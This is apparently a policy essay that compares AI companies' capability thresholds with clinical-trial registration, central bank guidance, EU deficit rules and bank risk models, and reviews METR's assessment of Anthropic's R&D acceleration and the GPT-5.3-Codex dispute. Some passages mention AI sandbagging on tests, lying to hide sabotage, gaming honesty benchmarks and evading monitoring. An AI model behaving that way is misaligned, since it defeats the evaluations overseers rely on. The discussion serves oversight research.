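A trial of a heart drug may record deaths, strokes, blood pressure and dozens of other outcomes. Researchers who choose the main outcome after seeing the data can pick one that happened to improve. ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry that US law created in 1997, makes this harder because researchers enter their main outcome there in advance.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looked at 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, and all 25 published later had. The treatment significantly improved the main outcome in 17 of the earlier trials (57 percent) but only two of the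 later ones (8 percent).

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If researchers had been free to call that measure the main outcome, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48 to 56 percent) could have claimed success, depending on how many of the two real successes were among the 12. That is close to the earlier rate.

However, every registered trial was also recent, so the comparison can't separate registration from other changes around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and NHLBI staff had become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin checked some other explanations and found, for example, that the share of trials using a placebo hardly changed, from 60 percent before 2000 to 64 percent after. They still say they can't show that registration caused the fall, and 55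 trials is a small sample.

Psychologists have a stricter format called the registered report. A journal reviews the plan for a study and accepts the paper before anyone does the research (Chambers and Tzavella, 2021). *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports with the first in each of 152 randomly sampled ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the registered reports.

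A registered report fixes the criterion, but it also removes much of the reward for a pleasing result, because the journal will publish the paper either way. Ordinary preregistration, in which researchers only deposit a plan, leaves that reward in place. *Preregistration in practice* cites two comparisons that covered preregistered psychology studies more broadly, and both found smaller gaps. In the first, 64 percent of preregistered papers had positive results, against 79 percent of papers that weren't preregistered. In the second, the figures were 48 and 66 percent. These studies used different samples, and researchers may choose registered reports for their riskier hypotheses, so we can't tell from these numbers how much each feature contributes. But they are consistent with the idea that removing the reward matters as much as fixing the criterion. A capability threshold doesn't remove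 the reward, because the developer still loses money if its model crosses the threshold.

### Plans that researchers quietly changed

Registration helps only if someone compares the plan with the published paper. The COMPare project at Oxford did this for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting standard that lets researchers change their outcomes if they disclose and explain the change. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) report in *COMPare* that 58 of the 67 trials departed from their plans without full disclosure.

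The papers correctly reported 76 percent of the 97 primary outcomes that the researchers had named in advance, and 55 percent of the secondary outcomes. The papers also added 365 outcomes without identifying them as new. An undeclared change isn't always biased, and Goldacre and colleagues didn't judge whether the changes altered any trial's conclusions. But eight studies in an earlier review they cite found that switching outcomes favoured significant results in half the trials.

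The COMPare team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of them, after a median delay of 99 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. The *New England Journal* replied that any interested reader could compare the paper with the registry and the protocol (the trial's detailed plan). That comparison took the team one to seven hours per trial, and only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol from before the trial began. *JAMA* said that inaccuracies in a registry were more a matter for the people who ran it. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* wrote that specifying outcomes in advance was "not an altar at which to worship".

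The editors were partly right, because a plan can turn out to be wrong. COMPare itself added two unplanned outcomes, but disclosed the change in its paper, which is all that CONSORT requires. The journals had promised to enforce disclosure, but they had little to gain from publishing evidence that they had failed to do so. An outsider who proves that an AI company has broken its framework could face the same problem if nobody with power over the company wants to act on the proof.

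The COMPare results also make it harder to credit registration alone for the change in the heart trials, because a registry entry that researchers can ignore shouldn't have much effect. One possible explanation is that the heart trials had a single funder, which championed transparency and was closely involved in most of the later trials. Researchers who wanted future funding from it had a reason to keep to their plans.

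Plans can also be too vague to check a study against. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined the first papers to carry a "Preregistered" badge in the journal *Psychological Science*, published between 2015 and 2017. It excluded 11 of their 38 plans, either because it was unclear which document was the final plan or because the plan lacked basic details such as a sample size or a statistical model.

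Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plans completely and one disclosed every change. The other 24 had at least one change that the authors didn't fully disclose, most often in the statistical analysis or the rules for excluding participants. Some deviations were trivial. For example, one study recruited 81 children instead of 80, and its authors reported this. The sample was small, and it came from the first years of the practice, so later authors may have done better.

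Claesen and colleagues recorded no deviation if a plan was so general that the published analysis could have fitted it. This was fair, but it made a vague plan easier to comply with than a precise one. The badge also went to authors whose plans nobody had reviewed. Similarly, a company can get credit for publishing an AI safety framework before anyone checks whether the wording rules anything out.

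### Thresholds and triggers at two central banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England cut interest rates almost to zero. They wanted households and businesses to believe that rates would stay low while the economy recovered. But a central bank may want to break a promise of low rates once the recovery arrives, an example of the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described. Both banks tried to make their promise more believable by tying it to a number.

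In December 2012, the Federal Reserve said it expected to keep rates near zero as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5 percent and medium-term inflation didn't exceed 2.5 percent. Unemployment was then 7.7 percent, according to *Fed to Hold Rates Down Until Jobless Rate Is Below 6.5%* (2012). The Bank of England followed in August 2013, saying it intended not to raise its main rate from 0.5 percent at least until unemployment fell from 7.8 to 7 percent.

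Both banks insisted that these numbers were thresholds, not triggers. A trigger sets off a fixed response, whereas reaching a threshold, as the banks used the word, ended their promise and left them to decide afresh what to do. The Bank of England's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) explains that no single statistic can describe the whole economy, so the Bank would reassess its policy when unemployment reached 7 percent but would not automatically raise rates. Its governor, Carney (2013), called the number a "way station" in a letter to the finance minister.

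AI companies use "threshold" both for a trigger, which commits them to act, and for a point at which they will consider whether to act, which is how the banks used the word. An if-then commitment is a trigger, whereas Anthropic's plan to consult experts if Claude 3 passed its misuse tests was a threshold in the banks' sense. A reader who mistakes such a threshold for a trigger will think the company has promised more than it has. People in Britain made the same mistake about interest rates. In a Reuters survey that the Bank of England (2013) reported in its November minutes, most respondents expected the first rate rise within two quarters of unemployment reaching 7 percent. The Bank didn't raise rates until November 2017, more than three years after unemployment had passed that level.

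The Bank also listed three "knockouts", any of which would end the promise early:

- the Bank's interest rate committee thinks inflation is more likely than not to be 2.5 percent or higher in 18 to 24 months;
- medium-term expectations of inflation are no longer sufficiently well anchored;
- the Bank's Financial Policy Committee judges that low rates pose a significant threat to financial stability that other measures can't contain.

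Anyone could check the unemployment figure, because the national statistics office produced it. The knockouts depended mostly on the Bank's own judgment, but outsiders could still comment on them. In *Forward guidance by the Monetary Policy Committee* (2013), the Office for Budget Responsibility, which makes the government's official forecasts, compared its own forecast with the Bank's conditions.

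The Bank badly misjudged how soon unemployment would reach the threshold. Carney wrote in his letter that it was as likely to reach 7 percent after the third quarter of 2016 as before it. It averaged 6.9 percent over the three months to February 2014, about half a year after the announcement. The Bank had used unemployment as an indicator of spare capacity in the economy. It had allowed for the possibility that unemployment would fall slowly because workers would become more productive as demand recovered. But productivity barely improved, and companies hired almost half a million more people instead.

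The Bank therefore reached its threshold while it still believed the economy had room to grow. In the *Inflation Report February 2014* (2014), it put spare capacity at 1 to 1.5 percent of GDP and said it would try to use this up over the next two to three years. It expected to raise rates only gradually once it began. Nobody can observe spare capacity directly, and the Bank's own committee members disagreed about how much there was. The Bank was now relying on its own estimate instead of a public statistic measured by someone else.

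Analysts called the new policy confusing, Johnstone (2014) reports in *Carney incorporates spare capacity into forward guidance*. The economist George Buckley wrote in *Carney's forward guidance replaced by traditional policymaking* that the Bank of England had given up a conditional commitment and returned to traditional policymaking. Financial markets reacted little to the switch, according to the Bank's *Inflation Report May 2014* (2014).

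US unemployment also fell faster than expected. In September 2012, most Federal Reserve officials projected an unemployment rate between 6.0 and 6.8 percent for the end of 2015, according to *Chairman Bernanke's Press Conference* (2012). By December 2013, the Federal Reserve was saying that interest rates would probably stay near zero "well past" the time when unemployment fell below 6.5 percent, as its chairman, Ben Bernanke, explained in *Transcript of Chairman Bernanke's Press Conference* (2013). It dropped the 6.5 percent figure in March 2014, when unemployment was 6.7 percent, and turned to a broad range of indicators. It first raised interest rates in December 2015.

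Both banks kept their promises not to raise rates while unemployment was above their thresholds, but this turned out to be easy. British inflation had returned to its 2 percent target by December 2013, so the Bank had little reason to raise rates early. The harm from keeping the promise, C in the earlier calculation, stayed low, so this episode is little evidence of what a central bank would do if C were high.

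The central banks' restrictions on themselves also ended when unemployment reached the threshold, whereas an AI developer's obligation to act begins when its model reaches the threshold. The developer therefore gives up the most at the point where the banks regained their freedom.

The difficulty of choosing a proxy does carry over to AI. The Bank had accurate unemployment statistics, good economists and long experience with the data. It still misjudged by years how soon unemployment would reach the threshold, and the unemployment rate stopped indicating what the Bank cared about. AI developers choose proxy tests for abilities that no model has had before, so they will probably make errors at least as large.

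Naming a number can also make officials reluctant to name another. In June 2013, Bernanke mentioned 7 percent unemployment when discussing cuts to the Federal Reserve's bond purchases, and markets reacted sharply. PBS NewsHour's *Bernanke vague on unemployment threshold for tapering* (2013) reported that by September he was avoiding any new figure for the purchases. An AI company that suffers for setting a precise threshold may also become reluctant to set another.

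### Europe's limit on deficits

European Union countries agreed in the 1990s to keep their budget deficits to 3 percent of GDP, apart from exceptional cases. Under the Stability and Growth Pact of 1997, a euro country that persistently broke the limit could be fined. The European Commission, the EU's executive, monitored deficits and recommended what to do, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member governments, decided. Germany had been the pact's strongest supporter.

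By 2003, both Germany and France had deficits above 3 percent. In November, the Commission asked the Council to move both countries a step closer to sanctions. The proposal failed to win enough votes, and the Council put the procedure on hold. The Commission went to the European Court of Justice, which ruled in July 2004 that the Council couldn't suspend the procedure in this way. But the Court didn't make the Council vote for the next step, and neither country paid a fine.

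In 2005, the governments changed the pact, keeping the 3 percent limit but giving countries more time to correct a deficit and more grounds for exceeding the limit. Previously, a recession had usually excused a deficit only if the economy shrank by at least 2 percent in a year. Under the new rules, any annual fall could excuse one, and so could a long period of very slow growth.

The EU's deficit limit was a clear, well-known number. Governments published their deficits, and nobody seriously disputed that France and Germany had exceeded the limit. Enforcement failed because it fell to ministers whose own governments might need leniency later, and the two countries in breach were the largest economies in the euro area. Having AI companies review one another's compliance could fail for the same reason.

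Supporters of the 2005 reform could reply that the original rule was bad economics, because cutting spending in a weak economy can make a slump worse. The Commission's president, Romano Prodi, had called the pact stupid in 2002 for being so rigid, and he may have been right. But the governments had known about recessions when they wrote the rule, and they loosened it only after two powerful members had broken it. A small country that had made painful cuts to stay within the limit had good reason to feel cheated.

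### Banks that measure their own risk

Banks must fund part of their lending with their shareholders' money, called capital, so that they can absorb losses. Riskier loans require more capital. Under the international Basel II rules, which countries began to apply in the 2000s, large banks could estimate the risk of their loans with their own statistical models, once a supervisor had approved the models. Regulators fixed the formula that turned the banks' estimates into a capital requirement.

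Capital is expensive for a bank, which gives it a reason to report low risk. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, used records of individual loans in Germany to study the effects of the new rules. They found that banks systematically underreported risk, and that those with more to gain did so more. A working paper version estimated that the banks' models understated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points.

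German banks adopted the new approach in stages, so the researchers could compare loans made under it with loans still under the old rules. The loans under the new approach defaulted more often and lost more money, yet the banks' models assigned them lower risk. An early version of *The limits of model-based regulation* reports that banks also charged higher interest on these loans. This suggests they knew the loans were riskier than their models indicated, though loan officers may simply have had information that the models left out. The study covers one country and one kind of risk, but it is the closest of these cases to an AI developer's position, because the banks didn't write the formula but still skewed its result by controlling the measurement.

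Regulators responded by limiting how much a bank could gain from using its own models. In December 2017, the Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, agreed on an output floor. The floor is based on a bank's risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and other assets counted in proportion to their risk, as calculated by a simpler standard method that is the same for every bank. Once the floor is fully in force, a bank can't use its own models to bring its total more than 27.5 percent below the standard one.

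Suppose the standard method gives a bank €100 billion in risk-weighted assets and its own models give €50 billion. With a basic capital requirement of 8 percent, the bank would need €8 billion in capital under the standard method and €4 billion under its own models. The floor raises its risk-weighted assets to €72.5 billion, so it needs €5.8 billion in capital. The bank can still lower its requirement with a favourable model, but once it reaches the floor, it gains nothing by making the model more favourable.

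A floor also has drawbacks. A bank whose loans really are safe must hold capital it doesn't need. If the standard method treats two kinds of loan alike, the bank may prefer the riskier kind because it pays more interest. Even so, Behn and colleagues (2025) argue in a later review that simple measures, such as the leverage ratio, are more transparent and more stable. The leverage ratio compares a bank's capital with its total assets and mostly ignores how risky those assets are.

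The AI equivalent of a floor would be a minimum level of security and monitoring for every model above a certain size, whatever the developer's own tests found. Some harmless models would have safeguards they didn't need, but developers would save less by testing carelessly.

### How an AI developer's position differs

The table compares these cases with the AI frameworks on who controlled the criterion and what it cost to break it.

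| Case | Who could see the criterion | Who measured | Who could change it | What a breach cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered trials | Anyone, if the entry was clear | The researchers | The researchers, though the registry kept earlier versions | Perhaps a critical letter, if the journal printed it |
| Central bank thresholds | Anyone | National statistics agencies | The central bank | Loss of credibility with markets and the public |
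| EU deficit limit | Anyone | National governments, with EU checks | The member governments together | A possible fine, if the other governments agreed |
| Bank capital rules | Anyone could read the formula, but few outsiders could see the models | The banks | Regulators and legislators | Demands from supervisors for more capital |
| AI safety frameworks | Anyone can read the wording, but often not the full tests | Mostly the developer | The developer | Mostly reputation, plus a modest fine in some places |

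AI developers control more of these steps than anyone else in the table. Researchers also have an interest in their results and take their own measurements, but they can't delete the registry's history. Central banks can rewrite their guidance at any meeting, but they don't produce the unemployment figures. The banks Behn and colleagues studied controlled the measurement but couldn't change the formula.

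Outsiders could also discover what the banks had done because loans are numerous and defaults are visible. Suppose a bank makes 10,000 loans and predicts that 1 percent will default, when the true rate is 2 percent. It expects 100 defaults and gets about 200. If the loans default independently, chance would rarely move the total by more than about 20, so the error is obvious.

Suppose developers release 20 models and claim that each has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, when the true chance is 2 percent. The chance of seeing no catastrophe is then 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent, compared with 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent, if the claim were right. An observer who sees 20 safe releases therefore learns very little about which figure is correct. A catastrophe would be more informative, but the purpose of the threshold is to prevent one. Researchers can still check smaller claims, such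 as whether a model that passed a safety test later helped someone with a lesser crime.

The bias also works in a different direction in AI testing. A drug company usually wants to find an effect, which a small or careless trial will probably miss, so sloppy work tends to hurt the company. An AI developer would rather find that its model lacks a dangerous ability, so weak attempts to elicit that ability help the developer.

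Drug regulators face a similar problem with non-inferiority trials, in which a company tries to show that its drug is not much worse than an existing one. If patients skip their pills or doctors record results carelessly, the two drugs look more alike, which favours the company. Regulators therefore look closely at how well the company ran the trial, and may also ask for evidence that it could have detected a difference. An AI company could offer similar evidence by training a model to have the ability being tested for and checking whether its test detects that ability. This is easier for some abilities than others, and training a model to help make biological weapons would create the danger that the test is meant to detect.

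AI also lacks an equivalent of ClinicalTrials.gov. Developers publish their frameworks on their own websites, and anyone can save a copy, but no independent registry holds a dated plan of the tests a company will run on its next model, the passing scores and the effort it will put into elicitation. A registry would be the easiest of the missing features to add. Companies could deposit plans containing sensitive material, such as biology questions, under seal and let an evaluator compare them with the results later. The journals' treatment of COMPare suggests that the registry would also need staff with time to make the comparison and authority to publish their findings.

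## Whether outsiders can tell that a threshold has been crossed

A registry of test plans would let outsiders check whether a company ran the tests it had promised. They couldn't use it to tell whether the model had crossed the threshold, because people at the company make several judgments in getting from the danger they fear to the decision they announce.

### From the danger to the decision

Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the threshold for High biological capability if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. The danger is that terrorists and other groups outside government will attack more often with such agents. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and help counts only if it goes beyond what the novice could get from the tools of 2021.

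Without the fixed date in its threshold, OpenAI could clear a new model because it adds little to what competitors' models already offer, and the competitors could say the same about theirs. Anthropic also uses a date in its threshold for new kinds of weapon, where the comparison is a team that has only the best AI models of 2023. Even with this date, OpenAI's staff still have to decide how much help is "meaningful".

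Developers must then choose a proxy test. OpenAI asks its models for sensitive information about five stages of making a biological weapon, from idea to release, and checks whether they can use relevant tools, for example to order materials online. Domain experts wrote the tests, which cover topics such as troubleshooting laboratory work. Someone still has to judge whether a model that answers these questions well would enable a novice to complete the work.

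Elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full abilities during testing, also requires judgment. OpenAI aims to test a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best supporting software available, but it treats any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. A model may also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. If that happens, OpenAI plans either to find a method that overcomes it or to use a cautious upper estimate of the model's score. Both plans require testers to notice the sandbagging.

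OpenAI sets passing scores in advance and calls them "indicative thresholds". A score above one of these means only that the model may have reached the capability threshold. The final determination also depends on OpenAI's "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests were. The Safety Advisory Group can find that the model did or didn't cross the threshold, or ask for deeper research such as a laboratory study. OpenAI's leaders can then reject its advice.

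This lets OpenAI correct a faulty test and lets staff take a suspiciously low score seriously. It also lets the company commit to a passing score before training a model and decide afterwards how much the score counts.

Suppose a model is dangerous, and the company has a 90 percent chance of getting through each of these five steps (the wording, the proxy test, the elicitation, the passing score and the determination) without missing the danger. It will then recognise the danger about 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). The figures are invented, and the calculation treats the steps as independent, though a company that is careful at one is probably careful at the others. But outsiders mostly see the wording and the passing score, and they could find nothing wrong with either when the error was in another step.

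### Which conclusion needs proof

A developer can promise to apply safeguards once it has shown that a model is dangerous, or as soon as it can no longer rule the danger out. The choice between these standards matters most when tests are imprecise. Suppose that a dangerous ability begins at 20 on some scale, that new models gain one point a month, and that testers can measure the ability to within five points. A developer that promised to act when it can't rule out the danger must do so when its models measure 15. A developer that waits for proof acts at 25, ten months later. If better tests reduced the error to two points, the gap would shrink to four months.

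The standard of proof also affects how thoroughly a developer wants to test its model. A developer that has to act only if danger is proven benefits from careless testing. If it must instead rule the danger out, and outsiders won't accept a low score without evidence that it tried seriously to elicit the capability, careless testing delays the release.

Companies have sometimes used the stricter "cannot rule out" standard. Anthropic did so when it turned on its biological safeguards in May 2025, and OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 as a precaution. But this standard also leaves some room for judgment, because testing can never rule an ability out completely and the company has to decide how much doubt to tolerate. OpenAI gives no figure. Two evaluators who agreed that a model had a 3 percent chance of being over the threshold could still disagree about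 whether that was low enough to rule it out.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

The threshold for AI that automates AI research in Anthropic's policy is one of the most precise in any framework, and outsiders have examined it more closely than most other thresholds. A model can reach it in two ways under version 3.4 of the policy.

One way to meet Anthropic's threshold is full substitution, which applies if Anthropic determines that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. If those staff cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for $5 billion would count. Anthropic wouldn't have to dismiss anyone, since the test is what the models could do. An outsider would need to know what the staff and the computing cost. They would also need evidence about the parts of research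 that models do worst, because a single task that still needs a person would prevent full substitution.

Anthropic publishes some figures relevant to whether a threshold has been crossed. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes an index that grades work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with full autonomy. By August 2026, Claude had reached AL4 for 26 percent of the work Anthropic measured, meaning it could do most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. It had not reached AL5 in any area, so if the index is accurate, AI was still some way from fully replacing people in this work.

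The other way to reach the threshold is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall AI capabilities at double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automated research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

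Anthropic explains the arithmetic in a footnote. If a company triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its algorithms in a normal year, the "effective scaleup" is ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, which gives 9 × 9, or 81. At r times the normal rate, the yearly scaleup is 9ʳ.

AI therefore has to more than double the speed of research on algorithms. If computing power still grows threefold in a year, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient to reach a total of 81. Since 27 is 3³, that is three years of normal algorithmic progress in one. If algorithmic progress only doubled in speed, the total would be 3 × 9, or 27, which is one and a half times the normal rate of overall progress.

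The 26 percent in Anthropic's index is weak evidence about this rate. If AI did that share of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would take 74 percent as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast. But the index also shows AI helping with more than 90 percent of the work, and it doesn't show how much time that help saves.

To check for a doubling, an outsider would need test scores and dates for all of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones. They would also need to know how quickly the models improved before AI did much of the research, and how much of any change came from more staff, more computing power or an unrelated discovery. Anthropic holds nearly all of this information.

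### How Anthropic judged its models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and its Risk Report from that month addressed automated research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report's evidence included internal research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used the models. Most of this evidence was not public, although METR had seen some of it through other work with the company.

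METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, its coarse questions, and the way Anthropic framed them. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

A small survey can miss people who think a model has crossed the threshold. For example, if 15 employees are asked whether a model could replace a junior colleague and all of them say no, as many as 18 percent of all staff might still say yes, and those could be the people who use the model best. A yes-or-no question about replacement also misses a model that doubles everyone's speed without replacing anyone. METR complained that the report's overall argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

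The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by the autumn, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average in informal Slack polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because one person's speed isn't the same as the company's. For instance, if AI made half of all research work 12 times as fast and didn't change the other half, research overall would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

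Anthropic reported later estimates as rates. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. Both numbers are below 2, but "at least 1.5" is a lower bound, so it is also consistent with a speed-up above 2.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a discrepancy between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, and it thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered an overall factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from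 the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement may have been literally true, but nobody can measure the pace of research well enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Anthropic reported only which side of the threshold its estimate fell on and left out how close it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

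### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR could say this because Anthropic had given it unusual access. The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied the company's internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models. These details come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

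METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Because the interval contains 2, the result does not settle whether the rate had doubled. It would require action from a developer that had promised to act unless it could rule out a doubling, but not from one that had promised to act only on proof of a doubling.

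The answer also changed with the method. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. METR said this figure might be lower because the data understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

The table converts the main estimates into yearly scale-ups, using Anthropic's example of a normal year with a ninefold scale-up. The conversion is rough because the index doesn't measure effective scale-up directly.

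| Estimate | Rate of progress | Ninefold year becomes |
|---|---|---|
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 | about 22-fold |
| Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 | at least 27-fold |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | about 1.7 | about 42-fold |
| METR, Anthropic's models | 1.9 | about 65-fold |
| METR, from an indicator in the private August report | 1.97 | about 76-fold |
| Anthropic's threshold | 2 | 81-fold |

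Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the one in the Haiku card because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Mowshowitz writes that without the internal models, a reader could still argue that there had been one jump and that the underlying rate of progress hadn't changed. An outsider limited to public models might therefore have reasonably concluded that Anthropic was far from its threshold.

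METR's baseline also differs from the one in Anthropic's policy, which requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress made without much help from AI. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow. If the policy's baseline was 20 percent faster than METR's, a rate of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. METR also noted that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

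Other parts of the wording favour the conclusion that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. The policy requires only that such a link be plausible, so even half that share might be enough. The policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic *expects*, and sets no deadline for it. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times.

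Ajeya Cotra of METR read the assessment alongside the policy and thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Her reading seems fair, mainly because the policy counts expected doublings, but Anthropic could reasonably dispute it based on the choice of baseline. Under the policy, Anthropic decides whether it has crossed the threshold, and the automatic outside review of its Risk Reports also depends on that decision. METR was inside the company because Anthropic had invited it.

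Other outsiders can't easily check METR's work. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk and reveal that Anthropic had made redactions. Some of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it.

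Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what drives the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and give others a roadmap for going faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its policy. His concern about a roadmap is reasonable for research methods, but it applies less clearly to a plain series of dates and scores, which would let other researchers repeat the main calculation without learning how Anthropic achieved the results.

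### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Critics can sometimes check whether a developer has kept its commitments without secret data. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI's reply was about what the framework's wording required. A reader can judge a claim like this by accepting the company's statement that the model counts as High in cybersecurity and checking what OpenAI had promised to do about such a model.

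The answer seems to depend on two neighbouring columns in the framework's entry for High cybersecurity capability. The safeguards column requires High-standard protections against misalignment, meaning protections against a model that causes harm on its own initiative, before "large-scale internal deployment". It sets no other condition. The risk column describes models that could get around OpenAI's own monitoring and restrictions, a danger it says arises "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability".

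A critic can read the safeguards column as applying to every model with High cyber capability that OpenAI uses widely inside the company. A defender can reply that the safeguards are meant to address the danger in the risk column, which a model without long-range autonomy doesn't pose.

The defender's reading makes the promise much harder to check, because a clear requirement for High cyber models would then depend on a second ability, long-range autonomy, for which OpenAI had set no threshold. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, enough to cause a High-level harm such as a cyberattack. It places this ability among its Research Categories, which cover abilities that researchers can't yet measure rigorously or that don't cause direct harm by themselves.

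Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI responds to long-range autonomy by requiring a safeguards report on misalignment if a model has High capability in any tracked area. One argument allowed in the report is that the model can't carry out the harmful task autonomously. So OpenAI could rely on a model's lack of autonomy, but it would apparently have to support that claim with evidence in the report.

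The critics' reading fits the text better, since a reader would look for a condition in the safeguards column, and there isn't one there. The defence has some basis, however, because OpenAI labels that column "guidelines" and lists the report on misalignment under "potential response". Those headings suggest that OpenAI didn't intend to be held to either passage.

OpenAI could settle the question for later models by adding a sentence to its framework. That wouldn't settle what the old text required when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, and under California's SB 53 only the Attorney General can take such a question to court. A company could instead name an outsider to interpret its framework before any dispute begins. The interpreter would need much less access than METR had at Anthropic, because the disagreement is about what a document means.

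### Replacing words with a score

A numerical threshold can remove this kind of ambiguity. xAI, for example, has a threshold based on an honesty benchmark, a fixed set of situations that test how often a model lies. If xAI names the test, the required score and the test conditions, anyone with access to the model can check whether it passes.

A model can pass an honesty benchmark and still be dangerous. A model that lies in 1 percent of all cases, but only to hide sabotage, would score far better than one that lies in 40 percent of trivial cases, and it would be far more dangerous. A model could also behave honestly during the test because it recognises the benchmark, or its developer could train it on similar situations until the score improved. Even an honest model can give accurate instructions for making a weapon. A numerical threshold like this makes clear what the company promised,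 but outsiders still have to judge whether the score has anything to do with the harm.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, a number that follows a model's general ability much more closely. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggested that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and promise not to pass a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought.

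Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Testers look at the probability it gave to the token that actually came. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

If a model gives the right token a probability of 0.5 and the next right token 0.25, its log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39) / 2, or about 1.04. Its perplexity, where lower is better, is e raised to that power, or about 2.8. This means the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

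Pachocki published OpenAI's scores for its base models, which have been through pretraining (the long initial training on large amounts of data) but not the later stages. The last column below is based on the assumption that he used natural logarithms, which is the usual practice.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
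| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
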